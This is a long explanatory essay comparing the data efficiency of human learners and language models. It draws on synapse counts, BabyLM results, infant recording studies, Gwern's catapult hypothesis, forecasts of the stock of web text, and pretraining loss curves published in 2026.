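If each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses counts as one parameter, training at 20 tokens per parameter would take 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, or about five million for every waking second up to age 18. A person who read for eight hours a day at 250 words a minute would need 34 million years to read that much, which fits Shulman's remark about many millions of years of education. By this reasoning the human brain is much too big for its data, since the 200 million tokens of language a person gets would suit a network of 10 million parameters, one ten-millionth the size of the brain.

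The most common objection is that a synapse may not be equivalent to a parameter. Millidge's low estimate of 10 trillion parameters for the brain would cut the requirement to 500,000 tokens a second, and the top of AI Impacts' range would raise it to 16 million. The LessWrong essay cites work by Beniaguev and colleagues, who needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate one detailed simulated neuron. But much of that detail may not be useful. Engineers describe a transistor with a 22-parameter physical model, for example, but in a computer it is only a switch. In any case, if words are the data, ten million synapses would have to be equivalent to one parameter to resolve the puzzle, which is far outside the range of these estimates.

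The choice of data unit matters much more. If every 16 bits from the optic nerves count as a token, the eyes supply about 750,000 tokens a second, which adds up to three per synapse by age 18. The shortfall is then a factor of seven instead of ten million. LeCun's early rate would give 40 tokens per synapse and no shortfall. Patel estimates that the senses deliver tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, but doesn't explain the conversion. Even 500 billion would be 4,000 times too few.

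These sensory totals can't settle the question, because the 20-to-1 ratio comes from networks trained on text. The ratio is different for computer code, and nobody has measured it for signals from an eye.

The calculation also assumes that compute is the scarce resource. The LessWrong essay argues that for evolution, the scarce resource was data. An animal can grow more synapses by using more energy, but it can't get a second childhood's worth of experience, so a very large brain with very little data may be the best option available even if it wastes compute. Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, speculates that networks with far too many parameters by the usual standard would learn to generalize the way people do if they were trained with large adjustments and strong regularization.

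The important question, then, is how much extra parameters help when the amount of data is fixed. Kim and colleagues' main experiments use 200 million tokens, which happens to match Patel's estimate of how much language a person gets. Their fitted law for single networks predicts that growing from 1.4 billion parameters to 100 trillion would lower the loss by only 0.035. That is an extremely long extrapolation, and their ensembles did better than single networks. Still, if brains learned from words the way these networks do, nearly all of a brain's synapses would be useless. Brains must therefore learn differently, or from something besides words, or both.

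### Patel's million-fold gap

Patel thinks brains learn differently from AI models. In the essay, Patel treats data efficiency as one definition of intelligence and argues that AI has made little clear progress on it. Developers have mostly added more and better training data, including examples that hundreds of human experts write for each new skill. A student might practise a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in training may attempt it hundreds or thousands of times.

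Patel and Han (2026) later tested part of this claim in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took one public training recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of them. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, so the balance could differ in large models.

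One reply to the June essay is that larger models need less data, and the brain is larger than any model. Patel guesses that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters, which makes the brain 20 times their size, but answers that even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less data. The Chinchilla formula bears this out. At the compute-optimal split, the size term is β/α times the data term. An infinitely large model has no size term, so its data term can grow to equal the old sum without raising the loss. The amount of data can then shrink by a factor of

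(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The largest data saving possible from a bigger model is 8.5-fold with the original exponents and 7.1-fold with the corrected ones, whatever the size of the original model. A model 20 times as large would need about a quarter of the data. Videau and colleagues' revised formula leads to the same expression for the limit, because raising the whole sum to a power doesn't change which models have equal loss. The Q Labs contest has produced a slightly larger saving, 12.9-fold, but it used ensembles and better training as well as larger models. All of these savings are far smaller than the gap between a child's experience and a training set, which is at least 50,000-fold.

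Several readers questioned using loss as the measure. In the comments on the Dwarkesh Podcast's website, one pointed out that people are much worse than language models at predicting the next token. This is a problem for any single ratio, because data efficiency means how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, and Patel compares total data without holding performance equal. A leading model has also learned more languages, laws and programming libraries than anyone could in a lifetime. A second reader suggested that a small fall in loss might make a model much faster at learning new tasks, which the Chinchilla formula would not show.

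Patel's best answer to such complaints is that models learn new skills inefficiently even after pretraining, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language. The LessWrong essay, published a few days before Patel's, describes how a good model can often use an unfamiliar notation straight away after seeing one example, or a new programming tool after being given its documentation. Both observations can be true, because Patel is writing about training that changes the parameters, while the LessWrong essay is about what a model can do with information in its prompt.

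Patel notes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and that even counting 16 years of earlier experience, the teenager needs at least a thousand to ten thousand times less experience than Waymo and Tesla have needed. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. The LessWrong essay gives about 200 million miles for Waymo's driverless cars and 10 billion for Tesla's customers. At an average of 30 miles an hour, those distances take 70 and 3,600 times as many hours as the teenager has been awake. Patel's range therefore fits Tesla but not Waymo, unless one adds the billions of miles that Waymo simulates.

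The essay also attributes some of this gap to the size of the networks. Tesla's current in-car computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The brain has 3,000 times as many synapses, so Tesla has to compensate for its small network with much more data. But Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher whose views the essay disputes, replied that even with the same data as a teenager, no existing algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours after 18 years of general experience.

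### People born blind or deaf

Patel argues that losing a sense does no serious damage, since blind people and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. We would expect serious damage if the senses supplied most of a child's training data. In a comment on the LessWrong essay, Byrnes adds the example of people who are both deaf and blind, and points out that a fair comparison would also count the images that leading models train on.

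In studies that Xie and Alanwar review, people born blind largely agree with sighted people about the shape, size and texture of animals. They differ most on colour, but they share sighted people's understanding of why objects have the colours they do. Blind people get much of this knowledge from language, and a model trained only on text learns part of it too.

But blindness removes less data than the argument suggests. Byrnes recalled, without checking, that vision makes up more than 99% of sensory input, but the older estimates in Xie and Alanwar's review put its share at about 90%, with 10 million bits a second for vision, a million for touch, and 100,000 each for hearing and smell. At those rates, a blind child still receives about 60 TB by age 18, close to the 72 TB of Qwen3's training text, and a child who is also deaf receives only slightly less. The figure for touch dates from the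 1980s and has no modern replacement. These cases show that people can do without sight or hearing, but not that they could learn from words alone, because nobody grows up without any senses.

The evidence from deafness is weaker than Patel suggests. Patel assumes that people who rely on signing and reading take in far less than 200 million tokens of language, but gives no measurement. A deaf child in a signing family may be surrounded by language all day. A shortage of language does seem to matter, however. When deaf children in Nicaragua created a new sign language, the first of them learned only an early form of it, and as adults they do worse on tests of understanding that other people can hold false beliefs.

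The sensory count has a different problem, because most of what a child sees is repetition. According to Le, LeCun welcomes this because a system that learns by predicting its input needs redundancy. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* adds that internet text is repetitive too. Both points are fair, but neither shows that a terabyte of video teaches as much as a terabyte of text. In Muennighoff and colleagues' experiments, even unlimited repetition of a text was worth at most 16 times the original. That cap doesn't apply directly to a child, because a familiar room is never exactly the same twice, but the thousandth hour in the room must teach far less than the first. Nobody has worked out how much less, so the 60 TB or 300 TB can't be converted into an equivalent amount of text.

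### Whether the gap matters

Patel thinks AI can be valuable without learning as efficiently as people do. It would make no sense to train a person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer. A company can train a model that way because it spreads the cost over billions of conversations. Patel expects inefficiency to matter more in jobs that regularly bring up problems unlike anything in the training data. The LessWrong essay similarly argues that models could replace many workers quickly even if they always needed a hundred times as much data as people do.

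A reader named Nathan objected in the comments on Patel's essay that researchers should build on what current methods do well instead of trying to fix their worst weakness. Patel agreed that AI companies have good reason to keep scaling up what works, but replied that the comparison with people shows what remains to be solved. A system that learned as efficiently as a person and could also train on far more data would be much more powerful than today's models.

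In June, Patel left open whether inefficient learners could do the AI research needed to produce efficient ones. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Later that month, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still held that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

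## Why people learn from so much less text

In August 2026, news reports said that babies still learn language far better than AI models do. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) cited no new experiment and drew on interviews that *MIT Technology Review* had published a day earlier. In one interview, Frank said that toddlers start speaking in sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words, whereas GPT-2 trained on 30 million words is "a nonsense generator".

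That remark is based on research in which people train networks on about as many words as a child hears. This is a fairer test than Patel's comparison of totals, because it compares what children and networks can do with roughly the same amount of data.

There are four main explanations for the gap. Evolution may have done part of the learning already, children may choose their experience well, the brain may have a better learning rule, or the brain may need less data because it is so large.

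### Networks trained on a child's ration of words

The best-known effort of this kind is the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words in the Strict track, or 10 million in the Strict-Small track. Frank estimates that a child surrounded by talk hears 10 million words in ten months and 100 million in a little over eight years.

The organizers supply a collection of text, but entrants may assemble their own within the limit. About 29 million of the 100 million words in the Strict collection come from transcripts of conversations with young children. Another 26 million come from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles and 15 million from a simplified Wikipedia, and most of the rest come from adult conversation.

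The BabyLM Challenge at first allowed any number of training epochs. Models may now process at most ten times their word limit, counting repeats. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for the change. More epochs had improved the 2024 entries, giving groups with more computers an advantage, and no child hears the same sentences dozens of times over.

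The winners of the BabyLM challenge have mostly changed the network or its training task. In the 2023 winner, each layer took as input a weighted mixture of the outputs of all earlier layers. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, learned both to predict the next token and to fill in hidden ones. Many entries ordered the text from easy to hard, but they seldom won.

The table shows the 2025 results. The score is an average over several language tasks, and the organizers supplied the baselines, including GPT-BERT.

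| Track | Word limit | Best new entry | Score | Best baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 million | Simple Diffusion | 58.4 | GPT-BERT | 63.0 |
| Strict-Small | 10 million | AMLM-Hard-Decay | 58.3 | GPT-BERT | 57.3 |
| Multimodal (text and images) | 100 million | BitMar | 49.0 | Flamingo | 55.8 |
| Interaction (with a teacher model) | 100 million | BLM | 54.4 | SimPO | 54.1 |

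Simple Diffusion is a masked diffusion model, and AMLM-Hard-Decay hides the tokens that are hardest for the model to predict. No new entry in the Strict track beat the previous year's winner. The organizers also gave prizes to models that resembled people, for instance by predicting which words readers spend longest on. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the 2026 challenge, which keeps both word limits and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

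These networks are large for their data. GPT-BERT has about 120 million parameters in the Strict track, while the 20-to-1 rule gives about 7 million for 100 million words. The Strict-Small version has 31 million, more than 40 times what the rule gives for its smaller dataset.

One common way to compare these models with people is BLiMP, a test of 67,000 sentence pairs such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, report that GPT-BERT gets 81% right after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. An ordinary GPT-2 gets 75% with the larger amount. Individual people agree with the official answers about 90% of the time, and guessing would score 50%.

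According to Charpentier and colleagues, some entries do about as well on the grammar test BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which Meta trained on trillions of tokens. So a network doesn't need trillions of tokens to learn basic grammar, and much of the extra data must go toward other things that large models learn. On GLUE, which tests understanding, the small models still score below both Llama and people.

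The organizers also wanted to test the models by putting instructions and examples in the prompt, but found that models trained on so little text can't reliably learn that way. Large models can, which makes them look like quick learners. The organizers cite work by Olsson and colleagues in which the circuits needed for this appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. By Patel's estimate, that is 12 to 25 times the language a person gets by adulthood, so a model needs far more text than a person does before it can pick up a new notation from one example.

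Bazin and colleagues found no consistent benefit from training language models on speech to children. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored the same on the BLiMP grammar test whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. This is some evidence against the idea that children may need fewer words because they get better data, with parents speaking to them slowly and simply about things in view.

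Images have not helped either. No entry beat the organizers' image-and-text models in 2024, and the only entry in 2025 did worse. This is weak evidence against learning from sight, because entrants had to use image features from a fixed network, and Charpentier and colleagues suspect this setup held the models back.

### Inherited structure

If evolution has already done much of the learning, childhood resembles the last stage of training, when a nearly finished network needs few new examples. The full training set would then include everything that helped the child's ancestors survive or killed them. The clearest evidence is that some prey animals can walk and even run within hours of birth, when they have had almost no time to learn from the outside world.

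The neuroscientist Anthony Zador developed this argument in *A critique of pure learning* (2019), along with a calculation that limits it. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each of four kinds, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits. Specifying the target of one connection among the brain's 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so specifying all 10¹⁴ connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Genes must therefore carry rules for wiring, such as which types of cell connect to which. Zador called the genome's limited capacity the genomic bottleneck.

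In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi, Koulakov and Zador tested how much ability can fit through such a bottleneck. They used a small network, standing in for the genome, to generate the parameters of a large one. The small network takes labels for two neurons and outputs the strength of their connection. It is too small to store each strength separately, so it has to capture regularities among them. The researchers compressed several standard networks by orders of magnitude this way, and some of the large networks performed almost as well as fully trained ones before any training of their own. On the more complex tasks, starting from the generated parameters also helped a network learn new tasks.

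A small genome can therefore carry a lot of useful structure, at least for recognizing images and similar tasks. But the researchers searched for the compressed rules with gradient descent, which adjusts every parameter using a computed error. Natural selection gets much less information from each life, though it has had hundreds of millions of years.

Language is a harder case because only humans have it. Chimpanzees raised among people don't acquire it. In the 1970s a chimpanzee called Nim learned about 125 signs, but the psychologist Herbert Terrace and colleagues found little evidence of grammar in the way he combined them. More experience of the same kind would probably not have brought Nim to a human child's level, so some inherited difference must matter.

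The genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees can't contain much stored knowledge of language. Their genomes differ at about 35 million single letters, or about 70 million bits (9 megabytes), and most of those differences probably do nothing. Morris and colleagues measured a network's storage capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter, so 70 million bits would fill a network of about 20 million parameters, which is smaller than GPT-BERT's Strict-Small version. Counting inserted and deleted stretches of DNA would raise the figure somewhat.

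A better way of learning could need far less space. Karpathy's entire program, including the network design and training procedure, takes 200 lines. So although the bottleneck means babies can't be born with something like a pretrained language model, they could still inherit a short recipe that makes language easy to learn.

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children must be born with constraints on which grammars they consider, because the sentences they hear fit many possible grammars, yet they settle on the same one. The usual example is how to turn a statement into a question. From "the dog is hungry", a child could learn to move the first "is" to the front. But that rule turns "the dog that is barking is hungry" into "is the dog that barking is hungry?" The correct rule moves the "is" of the main clause, which requires grasping how the sentence is built.

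Networks trained on about as much language as a child hears tend to get this wrong. In experiments reviewed by Bazin and colleagues, Yedetore and colleagues trained two kinds of network on speech from conversations with children, and neither reliably followed the correct rule. In other experiments, GPT-2 models scored barely above chance on forming questions, whether trained on 10 million or 50 million words. Children reach roughly adult grammar by age five, after hearing about 50 million words.

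This is consistent with inherited constraints on grammar, but it doesn't show that they exist. The failures could come from the network designs or from training on text alone, and Bazin and colleagues take no side between Chomsky and his critics. Wilcox (2025), writing for the BabyLM organizers, is more optimistic about the contest's results. The organizers think models can learn robust generalizations about language from a human amount of data, though not yet in a way that resembles how children learn.

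### Learning words from one child's recordings

The case for inborn knowledge of language is weaker for learning words. In 2024 Vong and colleagues trained a network on recordings from a camera that a boy called Sam wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings total 61 hours, according to Scientific American, which is about 1% of Sam's waking life in that period. The network received video frames paired with transcripts of what people were saying at the time. It learned to give matching codes to frames and words that went together, and different codes to those that did not.

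Vong and colleagues then gave the network a word, such as "ball", and four pictures. It picked the right picture 62% of the time, according to Popular Science's *How a baby with a headcam taught AI to learn words*. Guessing would give 25%. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored about 67% on the same test. The child's recordings provided only about 37,500 utterances, roughly one ten-thousandth as many examples.

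The psycholinguist Evan Kidd, who was not involved in the study, told Science News that infants may not need many built-in specialized mechanisms to learn words. That seems fair for common nouns. But those test pictures came from the same recordings used for training, and the network scored only about 35% on clean photographs of objects, not far above chance. It also learned from transcripts, so it didn't have to work out where one word ends and the next begins.

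For a more recent paper, *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) recorded families at home for 12 to 14 hours a day over most of a child's first 1,000 days. They trained a separate model for each of eight children on the sound of the speech around that child, which contained between 6 and 27 million words. The models began with random parameters and no list of words or speech sounds. One part of each model learned to divide the sound into short units, and another learned to predict the next unit. When a model could reliably predict a sequence of units, the researchers counted the sequence as learned and added it to a dictionary.

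The models learned thousands of words, and their vocabularies grew much as the children's did. Raviv and colleagues conclude that ordinary home life contains enough structure to learn language from. This counts against the claim that children need inborn knowledge of speech sounds or words.

But the match is less impressive than it sounds. Raviv and colleagues used three settings, including the learning rate and the amount of replay, to account for differences between children. They also gave the models clean synthetic speech generated from transcripts instead of the noisy recordings. They counted a word as known if a model could predict its sequence of sounds, whereas for children they relied on parents' reports of whether the child understood or said it. The study reveals little about how children learn grammar or meaning from so few words.

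### Choosing what to learn

Children also choose much of their experience. The psychologist Alison Gopnik argued in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (2020) that a long, protected childhood evolved partly to let the young explore before they have to be useful. If they explore well, they could learn far more from each experience than a network learns from each piece of text it is given.

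A learner that chooses its own examples can need far fewer of them. Suppose it has to locate a hidden threshold between 0 and 1, and each example shows whether one number is above or below the threshold. If the learner picks the number, it can always choose the middle of the remaining range, so 10 examples narrow the range to 1/1,024 and 20 narrow it to about one millionth. If the numbers are random, the expected range after n examples is about 2/n, so it takes about 2,000 examples to match the first result and about two million to match the second.

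Children sometimes choose to play with things they can learn more from. In a 2007 experiment, Schulz and Bonawitz showed preschoolers a box with two levers. When the experimenter pressed both levers at once and two toys popped up, the children couldn't tell which lever raised which toy, and they kept playing with that box even though a new one was available. Children who had seen each lever work separately preferred the new box.

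Gwern accepts that active learning could in theory explain the whole gap, but doubts that it does in practice. Children watch the same video hundreds of times. After first getting a Mario game as a child, Gwern spent weeks just jumping into the first pit to hear the sound effect. An adult exploring a new game carefully would learn much faster, even though children are supposed to be the efficient learners.

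Repetition may be more useful than it looks. *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026) reports that models in the Princeton study learned far fewer words when they received only part of a child's recordings, probably because they heard each word less often. Even with plenty of speech, the models struggled to learn words unless they replayed some earlier speech at the end of each simulated day. A child who asks for the same story again may be doing something similar, though it's hard to see what a thousandth repetition adds.

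Curiosity has helped artificial learners only modestly. *Scientists made robots curious like toddlers* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a simulated robot that learned language twice as fast once researchers gave it curiosity. A twofold speedup is useful but small next to the gap in total words, which is at least 50,000-fold. Feedback from a teacher hasn't closed that gap either. In BabyLM's interaction track, where a larger model corrects or grades the small one's writing, the best score was 54.4, well below the 63.0 of GPT-BERT, which was trained on text without such feedback.

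The home recordings are a stronger objection for early words, because the models in the Princeton study did not choose their training data and still learned thousands of them. Choice may matter more for learning how objects work. It is also hard to exclude entirely, because even the passive network trained on recordings from Sam's camera learned from what Sam had chosen to point it at.

### A better learning rule

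People might also need fewer examples because evolution has found a rule for changing the brain's connections that gets more out of each example than the one networks use. Networks use backpropagation, which computes an error at the output and works backwards through the layers to find how each parameter contributed to it. Most neuroscientists doubt that brains do exactly this, since a synapse seems to have access only to signals near it.

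Experiments on small networks offer some support for this. In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity* (2024), Song, Millidge and colleagues studied a rule in which neurons first settle into the activity that would give the right answer, and connections then change to make that activity more likely next time. They found that it disturbs existing knowledge less than backpropagation does and learns faster in several situations that animals face, such as learning from one example at a time. Nobody has shown that a rule of this kind lets a large language model learn from much less data.

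Since 1949, researchers have proposed many learning rules that brains could plausibly use, but Gwern objects that all of them do worse than backpropagation or at best about as well. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularize backpropagation, has suggested that GPT-4 may have a much better learning algorithm than people do. Gwern adds that human brains look like enlarged primate brains, with no sign of a major new mechanism. A superior rule shared by all primates could still make people efficient learners, but it wouldn't explain why only humans talk.

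The most direct comparison uses newborn chicks, because researchers can control everything they have ever seen. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University raised chicks in chambers where the only object was a shape on a screen, turning through a limited range of angles. The chicks became attached to the shape and later recognized it from angles they had never seen.

In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023), Pandey, Wood and Wood recreated the chicks' chambers in a video game engine, recorded what a simulated animal saw as it moved around, and trained networks on those images. The networks had no built-in knowledge of objects. They learned to treat images seen close together in time as views of the same thing, and then solved the same recognition problems as the chicks.

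So with equal visual experience, an ordinary network trained by backpropagation did not need more data than a chick. This weakens both the learning-rule explanation and the inheritance explanation for one of the oldest abilities animals have, where evolution's head start should be largest. The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers used labelled images to read out the network's answer, and the chick inherits its instinct to attach itself to an object. The task is also narrow, and a network that matches a chick on it may still learn to drive much more slowly than a teenager.

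### Sheer size

The remaining explanation is the brain's enormous size. But by the Chinchilla formula, even unlimited size would reduce the data needed by less than a factor of nine. Size could explain most of the gap only if very large networks learn in a way the formula doesn't describe.

In an essay first written in April 2024, Gwern suggests that memorizing too well prevents a model from finding the more general solution. The essay starts from the observation that networks and people fail in opposite ways. A language model can memorize a page after one reading and recall more facts than any person, but it makes strange mistakes on problems that differ from its training text. People forget almost everything they read and nearly all of their early childhood, yet they apply what they have learned to new situations.

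The proposal borrows from an effect called grokking. In 2021, Power and colleagues trained small networks on part of an arithmetic table. One network got almost all the training examples right within 1,000 steps but failed on the rest of the table until nearly a million steps. It first memorized the answers and learned a method only much later. Weight decay made learning the method more likely, apparently because memorized answers need larger parameters.

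Gwern thinks high learning rates could get a network out of the memorizing stage sooner. The reason is easiest to see with a single parameter w and a loss of λw²/2, where λ measures how narrow the valley around the minimum is. A step of gradient descent at learning rate η changes w to

(1 − ηλ) × w

With a learning rate of η = 0.03 and a wide valley of curvature λ = 10, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 0.7, and the network settles. In a narrow valley with λ = 100, each step multiplies it by −2, so the network overshoots further each time and leaves the valley. It can stay only where λ is below 2/η. In a real network, the width of the valley changes as the parameters move, so the network may land in a wider valley instead of diverging. Lewkowycz and colleagues described this in 2020 and called it the catapult mechanism.

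In Gwern's account, memorized facts need precise parameter values and so lie in narrow valleys, while a general method works over a wide range of values. A network with far more parameters than it needs has more paths between valleys, so it should train at a learning rate that repeatedly rises to knock it out of poor solutions and falls to let it settle. The link between wide valleys and general solutions is one weak point in this account, because Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that rescaling a network's parameters can make a valley narrower without changing what the network does.

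If brains learn this way, a child should memorize little, make odd mistakes for years and improve in spurts, as children do. Gwern also suggests that sleep may act like weight decay, by shrinking connections that grew during the day. On this view, the process would have failed in savants such as Kim Peek, who memorized whole books but had trouble explaining common proverbs, and left them learning more like a language model.

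Under the proposal, childhood could also be long because a large brain needs many small updates made one after another, which takes time even when there is little data. If only the number of examples mattered, a large brain should mature faster than a small one, since larger networks need fewer examples.

Gwern predicts that a network trained like this would look like a failure for most of its training and do badly on tests of factual knowledge, but generalize much better to hard problems. It should also be hard to fool with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. Gwern rates the whole idea "unlikely".

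The full version would need a network of more than 10 trillion parameters, and perhaps 100 trillion, trained on about 100 million carefully filtered and varied words. By the 6 × N × D rule, one pass through that text with 100 trillion parameters would take about 8 × 10²² operations, only a seventh of Chinchilla's training compute. Memory would be a bigger problem, since the parameters alone would take up 200 terabytes at 16 bits each.

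Gwern proposes starting with arithmetic, which models can learn in ways that work on most problems but fail on unusual ones. An experimenter would set aside the hardest 0.1% of problems and compare how quickly different training methods reduce errors on them as training increases. A method that works should reduce these errors faster, even if it does worse on ordinary problems. The experimenter could then look inside the network for a real arithmetic procedure. A second test, which could run on one graphics chip, would train small image classifiers with the unusual learning rates and check whether they became harder to fool.

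The experiments on heavily regularized networks support Gwern's case for training very large networks on scarce text, and the essay cites both Kim and colleagues' work and the Q Labs contest. Kim and colleagues' distillation result is also consistent with that case, because it showed that a small network could hold a solution that ordinary training had missed.

But in those experiments, loss fell smoothly as the networks grew, with no sudden jump, and the gains from size soon ran out. If the curve for single networks also held for brains, chimpanzees would be at almost no disadvantage for having brains about a third the size of ours.

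Gwern could reply that strong weight decay doesn't move a network far enough, and that loss on ordinary text is the wrong measure because it rewards memorizing common patterns. Both replies are reasonable, and the arithmetic test would address the second, but they also make the idea hard to refute. Gwern expects early attempts to look like failures, so an experimenter whose network never improves won't know whether the theory is wrong or the training was too short.

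## How much human text there is, and whether training has run short

Nobody knows how to make a network learn from as little text as a child does, so developers still want more text for each larger model, but the supply of human-written text is limited. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues forecast that training would use up the high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they revised this to between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. By then there was good evidence that carefully filtered web pages can train models at least as well as books and other curated text, which made the usable supply much larger.

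### From web pages to usable tokens

The revised estimate starts with the number of pages in Google's index, which Villalobos and colleagues put at about 250 billion, though it could be anything from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. For the length of a typical page they used Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that supplies most open training sets. Without the code that controls its layout, a page holds about 7,000 bytes of text. A token takes up about 4 bytes, so the total is

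250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes per page ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Repeating the calculation many times, with values drawn from the whole range of each input, gave a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95% interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl alone has about 130 trillion.

As a check, they estimated how much people write. User statistics from the large platforms suggest that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. The total for all years is about 3,100 trillion, which is an upper bound on the indexed web because it includes private messages and posts that search engines can't reach.

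Much of this text is not worth training on. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that between 10% and 40% of web text is usable once duplicates are removed, based on how much other researchers had discarded without making their models worse. At 20%, the median estimate leaves about 100 trillion tokens, counting each text once. They then multiplied by three to five to reach their main figure of about 400 trillion "effective" tokens, because Muennighoff and colleagues had found that a few extra epochs help nearly as much as fresh text.

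The stock of human text grows slowly. The amount of text on the average web page has grown 2 to 4% a year, but it is hard to tell whether the number of pages is growing. Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade, perhaps because old pages vanish as fast as new ones appear. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the whole stock grows 0 to 10% a year. At 3% a year, it would take 23 years to double.

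Demand for text was growing far faster. Epoch AI, where the forecasters worked, estimated at the time that training compute was growing roughly fourfold a year. If model size and training data grow in equal proportion, four times the compute requires twice the text. Training sets had grown even faster, by about 2.4 times a year, and the largest held 10 to 15 trillion tokens. At that pace, a training set of 10 trillion tokens would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years, which gives the forecast's median of 2028.

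Finding more text would help only briefly because demand is growing so fast. Private posts and messages could raise the total to about 3,000 trillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would delay the shortage by only a year and a half, and using them would gravely violate people's privacy. Paying ten million people to type for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, but it would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

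### The largest model the stock would support

The 20-to-1 rule turns these estimates into a model size. The table assumes that 20% of the raw text is usable and counts a repeated token as if it were fresh. (Four epochs are really worth only 3.7, which would make the four-epoch sizes about 7% smaller.)

| Raw text on the indexed web | Usable text | Largest model, one epoch | Largest model, four epochs | Compute for four epochs |
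|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 trillion tokens (low) | 26 trillion | 1.3 trillion parameters | 5.2 trillion | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| 510 trillion (median) | 102 trillion | 5.1 trillion | 20 trillion | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| 2,100 trillion (high) | 420 trillion | 21 trillion | 84 trillion | 8 × 10²⁹ |

The four-epoch run in the middle row would take about 85,000 times as much compute as Chinchilla. That row's one-epoch limit of 5.1 trillion parameters is close to Patel's guess for the size of today's leading models, but the match doesn't show that text is about to run out. Leading models are probably mixtures of experts, and developers train them on far more than 20 tokens per active parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, 100 trillion tokens are enough for 5 trillion active parameters, but at Qwen3's ratio of about 1,600, they are enough for only 62 billion. Villalobos and colleagues considered a smaller increase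 in the ratio, calculating that the shortage would arrive about a year earlier if developers trained on five times the usual number of tokens per parameter.

A developer who runs out of text at such a high ratio can still improve the model by making it bigger. Llama 3 70B was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, its limited size adds about 0.08 to its loss, and its limited data adds only about 0.03. Unlimited fresh text could therefore lower its loss by at most 0.03, whereas a model ten times as large, trained on the same text, would have a loss about 0.045 lower. The formula is less reliable at such lopsided ratios, but the difference is large enough to matter. Because larger models cost more to run, a shortage of text would raise these developers' running costs well before it stopped their models from improving.

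### The loss curves of 2026

In November 2026, Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's base models, which have finished pretraining but not the later stages. OpenAI tested them on a fixed set of its own code, which it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means the later model gives the correct token about 16% more probability on geometric average.

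Most of that fall is recent. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The loss then dropped quickly, starting with GPT-5.3. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss falls by 0.022 a year on the first and 0.156 on the second, about seven times faster. They plotted the newest point, an unreleased internal model, but left it out of the fit.

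Steady growth in compute would not produce this pattern. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a fourfold increase in compute removes about 22% of the loss above the floor that even a perfect predictor would have. If the first model is 0.40 above that floor and compute grows fourfold each year, loss falls by 0.09 in the first year and 0.07 in the second, so progress measured this way should slow a little each year. Something else must have changed at OpenAI, unless the measurement is wrong.

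Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on December 4. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary, METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, but the speed-up is less clear than OpenAI's. One likely reason is that Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies' loss levels can't be compared because they used different test text. METR now estimates OpenAI's speed-up at between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

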